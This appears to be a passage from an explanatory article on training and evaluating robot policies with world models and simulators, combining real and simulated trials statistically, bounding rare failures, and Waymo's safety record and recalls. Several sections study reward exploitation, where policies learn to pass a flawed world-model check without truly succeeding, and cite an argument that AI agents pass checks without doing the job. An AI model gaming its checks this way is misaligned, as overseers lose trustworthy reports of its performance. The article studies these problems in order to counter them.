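People can also control the predicted robot inside the world model to record demonstrations for a policy to imitate. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, and the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on the same amount of real data. Policies trained this way are less likely to exploit the world model's errors, because a person who sees a mug rise after a missed grasp can discard the recording, whereas reinforcement learning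 would reward the grasp.

### Exploitation in measurements

Jiang and colleagues used LIBERO, a hand-built simulator, in place of reality. During training, the policy's success rate in the world model kept rising, while its success rate in LIBERO fell further behind. After the team retrained the world model on attempts by the improved policy, the two rates moved closer together.

WoVR+ shows that a world model can evaluate policies well and still be risky to train them in. Across six combinations of task and policy, its predicted success rates correlated at 0.97 with the real ones. The team then used the same approach for a longer task, packing a phone into a box, which has four stages and takes about 70 seconds. Rollouts from the start of this task increasingly overestimated how often the policy completed the later stages. In one replay, an object drifted out of place and disappeared. A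 policy trained on such rollouts can be rewarded for closing a lid that it would have missed in reality.

Training on unusual actions may reduce the overestimate. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) reports that a model trained with exploratory actions overestimated success less than Ctrl-World, but the comparison used only ten attempts per task.

A policy trained in an inaccurate world model doesn't necessarily get worse, but it may barely improve. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) compares three versions of a world model on one group of LIBERO tasks. Training in the least accurate version raised the success rate by only 0.8 points, while training in the two better ones raised it by 13.8 and 33.4 points.

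### Comparing the defences

**Penalties for uncertainty.** The policy can train on R − λu instead of R, where u measures how uncertain the prediction is and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose u is the gap between the predictions of several copies of the world model, and it is 2 points for the careful grip and 10 for the shallow one. With λ set to 1, the careful grip's score drops from 85 to 83 and the shallow grip's from 90 to 80, so training favours the careful one. But copies trained on the same recordings can share an error, and if their predictions for the shallow grip match, its score will stay near 90. A large λ also makes the policy less likely to try better movements that are new.

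A related defence is to screen rollouts before a policy trains on them. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) argues for checking both whether the task seems to progress and whether the predicted robot follows its commands. The second check would catch an arm that drifts towards the mug without being commanded to, but it would miss errors in how the mug behaves if the arm moves correctly.

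**Short horizons.** WoVR starts some rollouts from images recorded shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, this raised the average success rate from 79.7 to 82.5 per cent. WoVR+ divides the phone-packing task into four stages, starts rollouts from images recorded at the beginning of each, and rewards the policy for finishing that stage. With equal practice on every stage, the policy packed the phone in 15 of 20 real trials, compared with 6 of 20 before training and 11 of 20 when rollouts always began at the start of the task.

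The last comparison is too small to prove that short rollouts are better. How the practice is divided among the stages also seems to matter a lot. When the team instead gave each stage as much practice as it would get in full-length rollouts, the policy succeeded only 4 times in 20.

Zhu and colleagues object that short predictions make it hard to define an accurate reward, which makes it easier for the policy to exploit the reward's flaws. WMPO therefore generates complete attempts and rewards only the final outcome. The concern is reasonable, because an arm rewarded for lifting a mug may learn a grip that lifts well but leaves no room to put the mug on the rack. WoVR+ avoids part of the problem by rewarding only completed stages, but people had to mark where each stage ends, and the team needed a separate judge for each stage. Shorter predictions therefore reduce the world model's errors,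 but developers must define more rewards correctly.

**Retraining the world model on the new policy's attempts** corrects it in the situations the policy now reaches. If the trained policy uses the shallow grip in real trials, the recordings will show mugs slipping, and the model can learn from them. Jiang and colleagues compared this with collecting more data from the original policy. On the same two groups of LIBERO tasks, a model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy led to a success rate of 75.8 per cent. Adding 1,000 more attempts by that policy raised the rate to 77.5 per cent, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy raised it to 82.5 per cent.

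They didn't retrain the model this way on the real arms because collecting the data would have taken too much work. Instead, they recorded attempts by several early checkpoints to get more varied behaviour. Retraining also has to continue as long as the policy keeps changing, since each new version may expose another error in the model.

**A real test set that plays no part in selection** shows how well the policy really performs, whatever kind of error was involved, though it doesn't stop the policy from exploiting the model. It is therefore the one defence the makers shouldn't omit. They have to keep the results out of training and the choice of checkpoint. If they look at the results after every round and keep the best policy, they are again picking the luckiest score.

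The makers could use 120 real attempts to adapt the model, 120 more to retrain it after the first round of training, and 100 for the final test. That is 340 trials, fewer than the 398 for comparing A and B, and would take about 16 hours on the mug arm. It is uncertain whether 120 attempts are enough for their task, and they would still need a pretrained world model to start from.

### Do fixed checks wear out?

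*The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that write software, argues more generally that every automatic check is only a proxy for what people want, and that training widens the gap between the two. The agent may learn to pass the check without doing the job, or the check may stop distinguishing good solutions from better ones. The paper concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the agent becomes more capable, so the checks have to develop along with it.

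Both problems can occur in a world model. The shallow grip is an example of the first. The second would occur if the model showed every rollout as a success when the real success rate was 80 per cent, because all rewards in a group would be equal and GRPO would have no learning signal. Retraining the world model on new attempts is a version of the paper's remedy.

The claim is too strong if it means that a fixed check is useless for training. In the real-robot experiments with WoVR and WoVR+, the policies improved considerably even though the world model stayed fixed throughout their training. These were short training runs on a few tasks, so they don't show how much longer the policies could have trained before exploiting the model. The results suggest that a fixed model can support a limited amount of training. Developers can find that limit by running real trials at intervals, as long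 as they keep a separate set of trials for the final test.

The paper's first difficulty, that people never fully specify what they want from a program, applies less to a world model, which mainly has to predict physics. The friction of a mug doesn't change when the policy improves. If the model were accurate for every movement the arm could make, improving the policy would not expose any errors. In practice, the model's accuracy depends on which movements are in the recordings, so recording new attempts helps.

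Wan and colleagues list three ways in which researchers test a verifier: its agreement with human labels, the performance of a policy trained on it, and how well it performs when someone searches for cases that it scores wrongly. Replaying old attempts in a world model is a test of the first kind. If the makers plan to train on the model's verdicts, they also need the other two. The third takes less work than it might seem. They can train a policy in the model for a while, pick the successes that look least like any recorded attempt, and run those actions on the real arm if it is safe to do so.

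Real trials avoid wrong predictions, but they don't ensure that the scoring matches what the makers want. If a policy is scored only on whether the mug ends up on the rack, it may learn to drop the mug from a height that saves time but chips the base. Training in a perfect world model would reward the same behaviour, which would continue until somebody noticed the chips and changed the criterion.

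## Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

A simulator's errors matter less if the makers of the mug arm can measure them. They can run a simulated rollout from the same starting condition as each real trial, calculate the simulator's average error, and correct the result of thousands of further rollouts by that amount.

### Correcting the simulator's average

In this invented example, policy A has succeeded in 45 of 50 real trials. Its makers copy the 50 starting positions into a simulator and run one rollout from each.

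| | Success in the simulator | Failure in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 43 | 2 |
| Real failure | 1 | 4 |

In the simulator, A succeeds from 44 of the 50 tested positions, or 88 per cent, so the simulated rate is 2 points too low. The makers then draw 5,000 more starting positions at random from the same range, and A succeeds in 84 per cent of those rollouts. The corrected estimate is 84 + 2 = 86 per cent. This is lower than the 90 per cent from the real trials because A did better in the simulator from the 50 tested positions than from the others. That suggests the 50 were slightly easier than the rest.

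A world model can replace the simulator. In *PiL-World* (2026), the real attempt and the world model's rollout start from the same image and use the same instruction and frozen policy.

In general, the estimate is

p̂ = Ȳ + w × (S̄_N − S̄ₙ)

where Ȳ is the average outcome of the n real trials, S̄ₙ the average of their n matched rollouts, S̄_N the average of N further rollouts, and w a weight. With a weight of 1, this gives the 86 per cent above. The two simulated averages have the same expected value, because their starting positions come from the same range. Their difference is therefore zero on average, and p̂ is unbiased however wrong the simulator is.

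The weight affects only the variance. The further rollouts are independent of the matched pairs, so the two variances add up:

Var(p̂) = (σ_Y² − 2wρσ_Yσ_S + w²σ_S²) / n + w²σ_S² / N

Here σ_Y and σ_S are the standard deviations of single real and simulated outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between them across matched pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

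w = ρ × (σ_Y / σ_S) × N / (n + N)

Substituting this weight gives

Var(p̂) = (σ_Y² / n) × [1 − ρ²N / (n + N)]

The first factor is the variance of the estimate from n real trials alone. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove this result for robots and vehicles in *Sim2Val*. In the table, ρ is about 0.70 and the best weight is 0.64, which gives an estimated success rate of about 87.4 per cent for A.

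When N is very large, the second factor is 1 − ρ². With a ρ of 0.7, 50 real trials are then as informative as 50 / 0.51, or about 98, would be without simulation, and with a ρ of 0.3, as informative as about 55. More simulated rollouts can't raise these numbers, so any further gain has to come from more real trials or a higher ρ.

Statisticians introduced the version with a weight of 1 in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. They designed it for problems such as classifying galaxies, where people label a few images and a computer model labels the rest. The version with an adjustable weight is an older method called control variates. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) used it to plan robot movements, and *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) applied it to safety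 tests.

The choice of weight matters when ρ is low. With the best weight, the correction can't increase the variance, at least in theory. With a weight of 1, it reduces the variance only if the difference between real and simulated outcomes varies less than the real outcomes do, a rule that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also gives. If real and simulated outcomes vary equally, ρ must be above 0.5.

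### Agreement on single trials

Most simulator and world-model studies report correlations across policies, which reveal little about ρ. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), for example, a world model predicted the success rates of six policies, each in 90 matched sessions, with a correlation of 0.983. This shows that the model could identify which policies succeed often, but not whether it could predict which of a policy's 90 sessions would succeed.

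Suppose a simulator ignores the scene and decides each rollout by drawing a random number, with success rates of 90 per cent for policy A, 80 for B, 60 for C and 30 for D. If these are also the real success rates, the correlation across policies is 1. But ρ within each policy is 0, because the draw does not depend on where the mug is, so the simulated rollouts add no precision to 50 real trials. A simulator can also rank policies badly and still have a high ρ within each one, in which case the correction removes its bias for each policy separately.

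Counts of single attempts are rarer. The counts from the DreamTrue study, described earlier, give a ρ of about 0.80 for its own world model and 0.67 for Ctrl-World. These figures are probably too high for a single policy because they pool four policies and three tasks. They also come from replaying recorded actions, which are not available for the N further rollouts. The makers would have to let the policy respond to the world model's images in both those rollouts and the matched ones.

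Contact is one of several things that keep ρ low. *R2S-Eval* (2026) reports that small errors in an object's starting position can change the timing of contact, so that a movement that succeeded in reality fails in simulation.

A large bias also limits ρ when outcomes are either success or failure. In the earlier simulator, A succeeded in 70 per cent of rollouts. Even if every one of those successes matched a real success, ρ could not exceed 0.51, and combining 50 real trials with simulated ones would give a less precise estimate than 70 real trials alone.

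Chance also limits how much a simulator can help. In an earlier example, A succeeded 98 per cent of the time when the mug was near the arm and 58 per cent when it was at the far edge, with four-fifths of the mugs near. Suppose a perfect simulator has exactly these probabilities. With one rollout per starting position, ρ is only 0.28, because chance affects each real trial and each rollout independently. If the makers instead average many rollouts from each position, ρ rises to 0.53, and 50 real trials combined with the simulator are as informative as about 70 real trials alone, instead of 54.

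### How many real trials the studies saved

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* introduces SureSim, a method that applies prediction-powered inference to robot arms. The team tested two policies on picking up and placing about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a simulated copy of each object from a single photograph. They used the averaging method above, with 20 slightly different rollouts for each real starting position. Luo and colleagues instead used control variates, for a car and a four-legged robot.

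| Test | Matched pairs | ρ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SureSim, policy trained only on tomatoes | 60 | 0.70 | Saved over 25% of real trials |
| SureSim, π0 from four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Saved over 20% |
| SureSim, π0 from three easier positions | 60 | −0.05 | Saved nothing |
| Luo and colleagues, car at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | Worth 807 real samples |
| Luo and colleagues, four-legged robot | 200 | 0.07 | Saved almost nothing |

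In the first test, each of the 60 real scores is an average over five attempts. By the variance formula, 60 real scores combined with 700 further simulated ones, at a correlation ρ of 0.70, should give the same precision as about 109 real scores alone, so 45 per cent fewer real scores are needed. SureSim saves less, probably because its confidence intervals are wider so that they remain valid for small samples and any scores between 0 and 1.

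In the third test, the policy π0 almost always succeeded. Its average score was 0.98, so there was hardly any variation for the simulator to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores did.

The car's result is exceptional. Luo and colleagues measured its distance to the nearest other vehicle, in a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. Much of the high ρ probably comes from measuring a distance, which carries more information than a pass or fail, and from starting the simulated car in a copy of the real scene. The number of rollouts limited the gain, because with 781 further simulated rollouts, even a perfect simulator would have made the 138 real samples only as informative as 138 + 781 = 919 real samples.

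For the four-legged robot, the team used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a small model that predicts the real speed error from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised ρ to 0.62. The team calculated that 145 trials would then give as precise an estimate as 200 without the simulations, but this leaves out the 50 trials used for training. With those included, the variance fell by about 6 per cent, so 200 trials gave an estimate as precise as about 212 would without the simulations. Training the small model on older data would leave all 200 trials available for the estimate.

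*Beyond Binary Success*, a 2026 paper on the MetaFine test framework (not the paper of the same title on comparing policies), reports three separate estimates with 20 real trials of π0.5. The correction reduced their standard deviation from 11.5 percentage points to 2.6. Such a large reduction was probably luck, because three estimates are too few to measure a standard deviation reliably. The paper's counts for 60 matched pairs give a ρ of about 0.32, which should reduce the standard deviation only to about 10.9. With a weight of 1, pairs like these would make the estimate less certain.

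Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, object that both methods remain limited by the small number of real trials, however many rollouts there are. Their method uses a collection of simulators to predict whether the next real result will be above or below the running average, and gives that result more weight when the prediction is confident. It does not correct the simulator's bias. In a test with a real arm that moved a bucket, most collections led to a more accurate average than equal weighting did, but a deliberately skewed one did not. The evidence is thin because the 90 test series were overlapping stretches of the same 119 trials. The practical version of the method also has no guarantee of accuracy.

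Simulation can also help within a trial. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) resets a simulator to each recorded real state, repeats the real action and compares the simulated result with the real one. Errors therefore build up over only one step. But the method is for training policies, not measuring their success rates.

The makers may avoid more real trials by changing how they score them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a reduction of about 45 per cent from scoring partial progress and stopping early, neither of which requires a simulator.

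They also want to compare A and B. If ρ were 0.7 for both policies and they could run as many simulated rollouts as they needed, they would need about 102 real trials per policy instead of 199. But *Beyond Binary Success*, the paper on comparing policies, notes that existing rigorous methods for combining real and simulated results don't cover comparisons. The 102 is therefore a planning estimate without a guaranteed error rate.

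### When the correction fails

**The real trials don't represent the conditions of interest.** Suppose half the mugs in a kitchen are glass. The simulator's success rate is 5 points too low for ordinary mugs and 20 points too high for glass ones, so the right correction is −7.5 points. If the makers use only ordinary mugs in their real trials, they will add 5 points instead, and the estimate will be 12.5 points too high.

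SureSim's experiments may have a mild form of this problem. Its additional rollouts used objects from a simulated library, because no simulated copies of thousands of real objects exist. In the test with four starting positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.82 on copies of the real objects and 0.77 on the library objects, so the correction lowered the estimate by almost 5 points. If the library objects are harder than the real ones, the correction made the estimate worse.

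Choosing informative conditions, as *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* does, can also bias the plain average difference, because the chosen trials are no longer a random sample.

**The makers tuned the simulator on the same trials.** If they adjust the friction until the simulator reproduces all 50 real outcomes, the measured bias is zero, but the actual bias may still be large for other starting positions. The same applies to a world model trained on recordings of those trials. The makers could tune with 25 trials and calculate the correction from the other 25.

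**The policy has changed.** *Physical AI* warns that a correction holds only for the policies and conditions it was measured on. A policy trained inside the world model is the worst case. In the earlier shallow-grip example, the model's error grew from 1 percentage point to 50 during training, so a correction measured before training would have left an error of 49 points.

**There are very few pairs.** Suppose the makers run ten, and the simulator gets every outcome right. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, even though the simulator could still be wrong about a quarter of the time. In a test where one simulator stood in for reality, the SureSim team found that intervals from ordinary control variates could become less reliable as the number of rollouts grew. SureSim avoids this by using wider intervals when there are few pairs.

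### Dividing a fixed budget

Let M be the total number of rollouts, n + N. The variance formula then becomes

Var(p̂) = σ_Y² × [(1 − ρ²) / n + ρ² / M]

Real trials reduce the first term and rollouts reduce the second. If a trial costs c_R and a rollout c_S, the best division is the one at which another dollar reduces the variance equally whichever way the makers spend it:

(1 − ρ²) / (n² × c_R) = ρ² / (M² × c_S)

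This gives the number of rollouts per real trial:

M / n = √[ρ² / (1 − ρ²) × c_R / c_S]

Suppose the arm and its attendant cost 30 dollars an hour, so a trial costs about 1.40 dollars, and the makers have 70 dollars, enough for 50 trials. A world-model rollout costs about 14 cents, as estimated earlier from Jeon and colleagues' computing times. With a ρ of 0.7, the best division is about 38 trials and 118 rollouts, which together give an estimate as precise as 57 trials would. If a rollout in a hand-built simulator costs a thousandth as much as a real trial, the best division is about 48 trials and 1,500 rollouts, which match the precision of about 91 trials.

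Rollouts are worth buying at all only if

c_S / c_R < [(1 − √(1 − ρ²)) / ρ]²

With a ρ of 0.7, a rollout has to cost less than a sixth as much as a real trial to be worth running. With a ρ of 0.3, it has to cost less than about a fortieth as much, so the makers should spend the whole 70 dollars on real trials if their only alternative is the world model. These limits don't include the cost of building the simulator or world model.

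The makers won't know ρ beforehand, but they can run about 30 matched pairs, estimate ρ from them and then divide the rest of the money. Thirty pairs give only a rough estimate, since an observed ρ of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.85. If the true value is 0.45, rollouts are worth using only if each costs less than about an eighteenth as much as a trial, and the world model at 14 cents would no longer be worth using.

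## Showing that serious failures are rare

With fifty real trials and a good simulator, the makers of the mug arm can get a fair estimate of how often policy A racks a mug. But A probably won't swing a mug into somebody's hand in any of those trials. With no such failures to count, the makers can only estimate an upper limit on how often they happen.

### What clean trials can prove

If every trial has the same chance p of a serious failure and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

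(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 50 clean trials, the makers can rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 clean trials, which would take 59 days of nonstop running at 170 seconds each. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 isn't very safe, because an installed arm that racks 200 mugs a day would have a serious failure about every 50 days.

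One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, or 93 days. A policy that meets the target may easily fail once. If A's true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the target rate, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND made this calculation for road deaths. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

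The calculation assumes that each mile is an independent test with the same risk, so the software can't change during those years and the test miles have to resemble the miles the cars will later drive. It also assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Even a car twice as safe as the average driver has only a 22 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

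### Making dangerous conditions more common

Most of those 30,000 mug trials would involve dry mugs in empty kitchens, where serious failures are unlikely. In a simulator, the makers can test dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then correct the estimated failure rate to account for the difference. This method is called importance sampling.

Suppose that 1 attempt in 100 involves a wet mug, and that a serious failure means the mug flies out of the gripper. The makers run 10,000 rollouts, half with wet mugs and half with dry ones. The mug flies out in 50 of the 5,000 wet rollouts and in none of the dry ones. That is 1 failure in 200 rollouts, but wet mugs were 50 times as common in the test as they are in use. The makers therefore multiply each failure by

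weight = probability of the condition in use / probability of the condition in the test

For a wet mug, the weight is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000.

If the makers had sampled wet mugs as rarely as they occur in use, 10,000 rollouts would have produced one failure on average, and quite possibly none or three. The 50 weighted failures give a standard error of about 14 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 rollouts for the same precision.

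The result depends heavily on the weights. If 3 per cent of mugs in use are wet, the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A single failure with a dry mug would have a weight of 1.98 and nearly triple the estimate. Mugs with cracked handles add nothing to the estimate if no rollout includes one, however dangerous they are. The simulator also has to model wet mugs accurately, which is harder than modelling dry ones.

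The makers could apply the same idea to real trials. If they run 300 trials with wet mugs without a failure, the failure rate with wet mugs is below 1 per cent, and wet mugs add less than 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. But the dry mugs still need about 30,000 clean trials, unless the makers have another good reason to think they are safe.

### Letting an algorithm look for trouble

Somebody had to suspect wet mugs before the makers could test more of them. Adaptive stress testing automates that search by treating the robot's surroundings as an opponent. At each step of a rollout, an algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as noise in the camera image, a nudge to the mug or a delay in the motors. It earns a reward for causing a failure and pays a penalty for unlikely disturbances. Over many rollouts it learns to find the sequence x₁, x₂, …, x_T that ends in a failure and has the highest value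 of

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

where p is the probability of each disturbance in use. The penalty matters because almost any policy fails if someone hits the arm hard enough. Suppose a blow that hard has a probability of 1 in a million, while three small nudges in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 50, also make the arm drop the mug. The three nudges together have a probability of 1 in 125,000, so they are eight times as likely as the blow and more worth fixing. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Koren and colleagues used the method on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

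The search finds a failure for an engineer to fix, but it doesn't estimate the overall failure rate. The most likely failure here has a probability of 8 in a million, but a thousand other failures, each with a probability of 1 in a million, would add up to 1 in 1,000.

Feng, Sun and colleagues combined a learned search with weighting in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). They trained the simulated cars around a test vehicle to choose when to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in sharply. Nearly every moment in ordinary traffic is harmless and gives a network very little to learn from, so the team trained the network only on the critical moments. In the tests, the simulated cars mostly drove as people do but made dangerous moves more often, and the weights corrected for this. The team also drove a real automated car on a highway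 track and an urban track, with simulated traffic around it.

They report that this method evaluates a vehicle 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. Testing the mug arm 1,000 times faster would take about 85 minutes instead of 59 days.

The claimed speed-up is in the number of test miles needed to estimate a crash rate with a given precision. The estimate applies to traffic that the team modelled from recordings of human drivers. If people in another city cut in twice as often, the estimate will be wrong there, and the speed-up won't correct it. The surrounding cars in the track tests were simulated, so the tests also couldn't show whether the car's cameras would have missed a real one. The method covers accidents that other drivers help to cause, not hazards such as a flooded road.

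### Events that nobody has recorded

A learned world model predicts rare failures least reliably because its training data contains few examples of them. If one attempt in 10,000 ends in a serious failure, 20,000 recorded attempts will include about two, far too few to correct the model's tendency to predict success.

False failures matter even more when the true rate of serious failures is as low as 1 in 10,000. If the model misses half of these failures and wrongly shows only 1 success in 1,000 as a failure, the apparent rate is about 10 times too high, and about 95 per cent of the failures in the videos are false. Even DreamTrue showed 11 per cent of successes as failures. Errors of that size are tolerable when a policy fails one time in five, but they make an estimate of 1 in 10,000 meaningless.

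Checking such a model is also harder than doing the count it is meant to replace. The makers need 29 real failures to show that the model misses fewer than 10 per cent of them. At 1 failure in 10,000 trials, collecting that many would take 290,000 trials, or about 19 months of nonstop work.

The best argument for using world models here is that they can learn about rare events from other people's videos. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, makes this argument in *The Waymo World Model*. The company took Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind already trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and adapted it to generate lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado,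 a flooded street, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way, some of which its cars had never recorded. Wayve's edited driving scenes, mentioned earlier, serve the same purpose.

These scenes can be useful even if they are partly wrong. If the driving software speeds up towards a generated elephant, engineers can look into why, and they may find a fault that also affects horses. But stopping in time is evidence of safety only if the elephant moved like a real one and the brakes worked as they would on that road.

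Waymo's announcement includes videos of these events but no figures on how closely they match reality. Engineers could get such figures by holding back recordings of real near-misses, starting the model a few seconds before each one and counting how often the same danger develops. They could also re-enact some generated scenes on a test track, much as the Gemini Robotics Team did with props. Neither method is practical for a tornado, but engineers could still check parts of extreme scenes, such as whether the car's stopping distance on generated snow matches measured distances.

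An engineer who types "elephant" to generate a test scene has chosen that condition by hand. Even if the scene is perfectly realistic, generating it doesn't show how often the condition would occur in real use, so the test result can't be weighted to estimate a failure rate.

Waymo could generate floods with its world model, but its cars still had a fault in how they responded to one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road on 20 April 2026, about two months after the announcement. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The filing doesn't mention the world model, so it isn't evidence that the model predicted floods wrongly.

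### Releasing a machine in stages

Eventually, the remaining evidence has to come from use. A developer can limit the harm by first running the robot with a person ready to take over, then running it unsupervised in a small area, and expanding the service only if its record is good. The mug arm would start in a kitchen with somebody at the emergency stop. Later, 20 arms in 20 kitchens could make 30,000 attempts in seven and a half days, without any resets. The people in those kitchens would bear part of the risk, and an injury there would be as irreversible as one in a test.

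Waymo has taken this approach for years. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's published safety data.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
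| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that operators must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because people fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without this increase, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

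The first row is based on only about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 58. If the benchmark is right, the exact 95 per cent interval still implies a reduction of at least 85 per cent. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of these cities gets much snow. The human drivers include drunk and tired ones, so the figures show an improvement over current traffic but don't establish one over a careful driver.

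The company analysed its own record here, though it used methods from peer-reviewed papers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides an independent check, from a research body that American insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In Austin it had 4 per cent more, but on a small sample. The researchers had to judge from each report whether someone would have called the police, so the exact percentages are debatable. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

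This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile on these streets, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died in any of the crashes, 271.3 million miles would show only that the rate is below about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The software also changed many times over those miles. According to Waymo (2026), the fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a version used for eight weeks covers about 32 million miles. If nobody died during those eight weeks, the data would rule out only death rates above about 9 per 100 million miles.

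### The school-bus fault

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on while the bus was still loading or unloading. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December, explains how this happened.

Waymo's software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. The fault came from the combination of the new prediction method and the existing feature, though each had a sensible purpose. Waymo put the release into wide use in mid-September, and its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September.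 The company had driven over 100 million miles by July, but those miles used earlier software and so could not reveal a fault introduced in August.

Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem either, because no car hit anyone. The evidence came from monitoring, 12 traffic citations and reports from the public. In the incident that led to the federal investigation, according to NHTSA (2025), a car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its stop arm, near students who were getting off.

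Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after validation that the filing describes as successful, but the violations continued. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A test of the driving software alone would have missed the error, because the remote assistant made it.

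NHTSA later opened a second inquiry to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Some incidents may have had an earlier cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases since May, which was three months before the release given as the cause in the filing.

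A fault that testing had missed appeared once the cars were in use, and further use showed that the first fix was incomplete. Staged release is supposed to reveal such problems, but by then the fault was in more than 3,000 cars. A new release could go through the stages again, starting with a few cars, but those cars would encounter few school buses.

A developer or regulator can also reverse a stage. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its cars drove into active construction zones, and that Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so Waymo's good record on city streets did not cover them.

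### What regulators ask of simulated evidence

In the United States, NHTSA doesn't approve driving systems before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its standards, and the agency investigates if something goes wrong. Many other countries require approval first, so their authorities have to decide how far to trust simulated results.

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a system has to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer has to argue this in a safety case, a structured set of claims with the evidence for each. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the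 vehicles in service. The rules rely more on the safety case and this monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

Simulated evidence has to pass a credibility assessment. EU rules for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, also include criteria for judging results from virtual tests. Applied to the mug arm, an assessment of this kind would go roughly as follows:

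1. State what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where it stops being valid.
2. Record which version produced each result and where its data came from.
3. Check that the code solves its own equations correctly, and vary uncertain inputs such as friction to see which ones change the verdict.
4. Run the same tests on the real arm and compare the results.
5. Estimate the remaining error and explain any disagreement.

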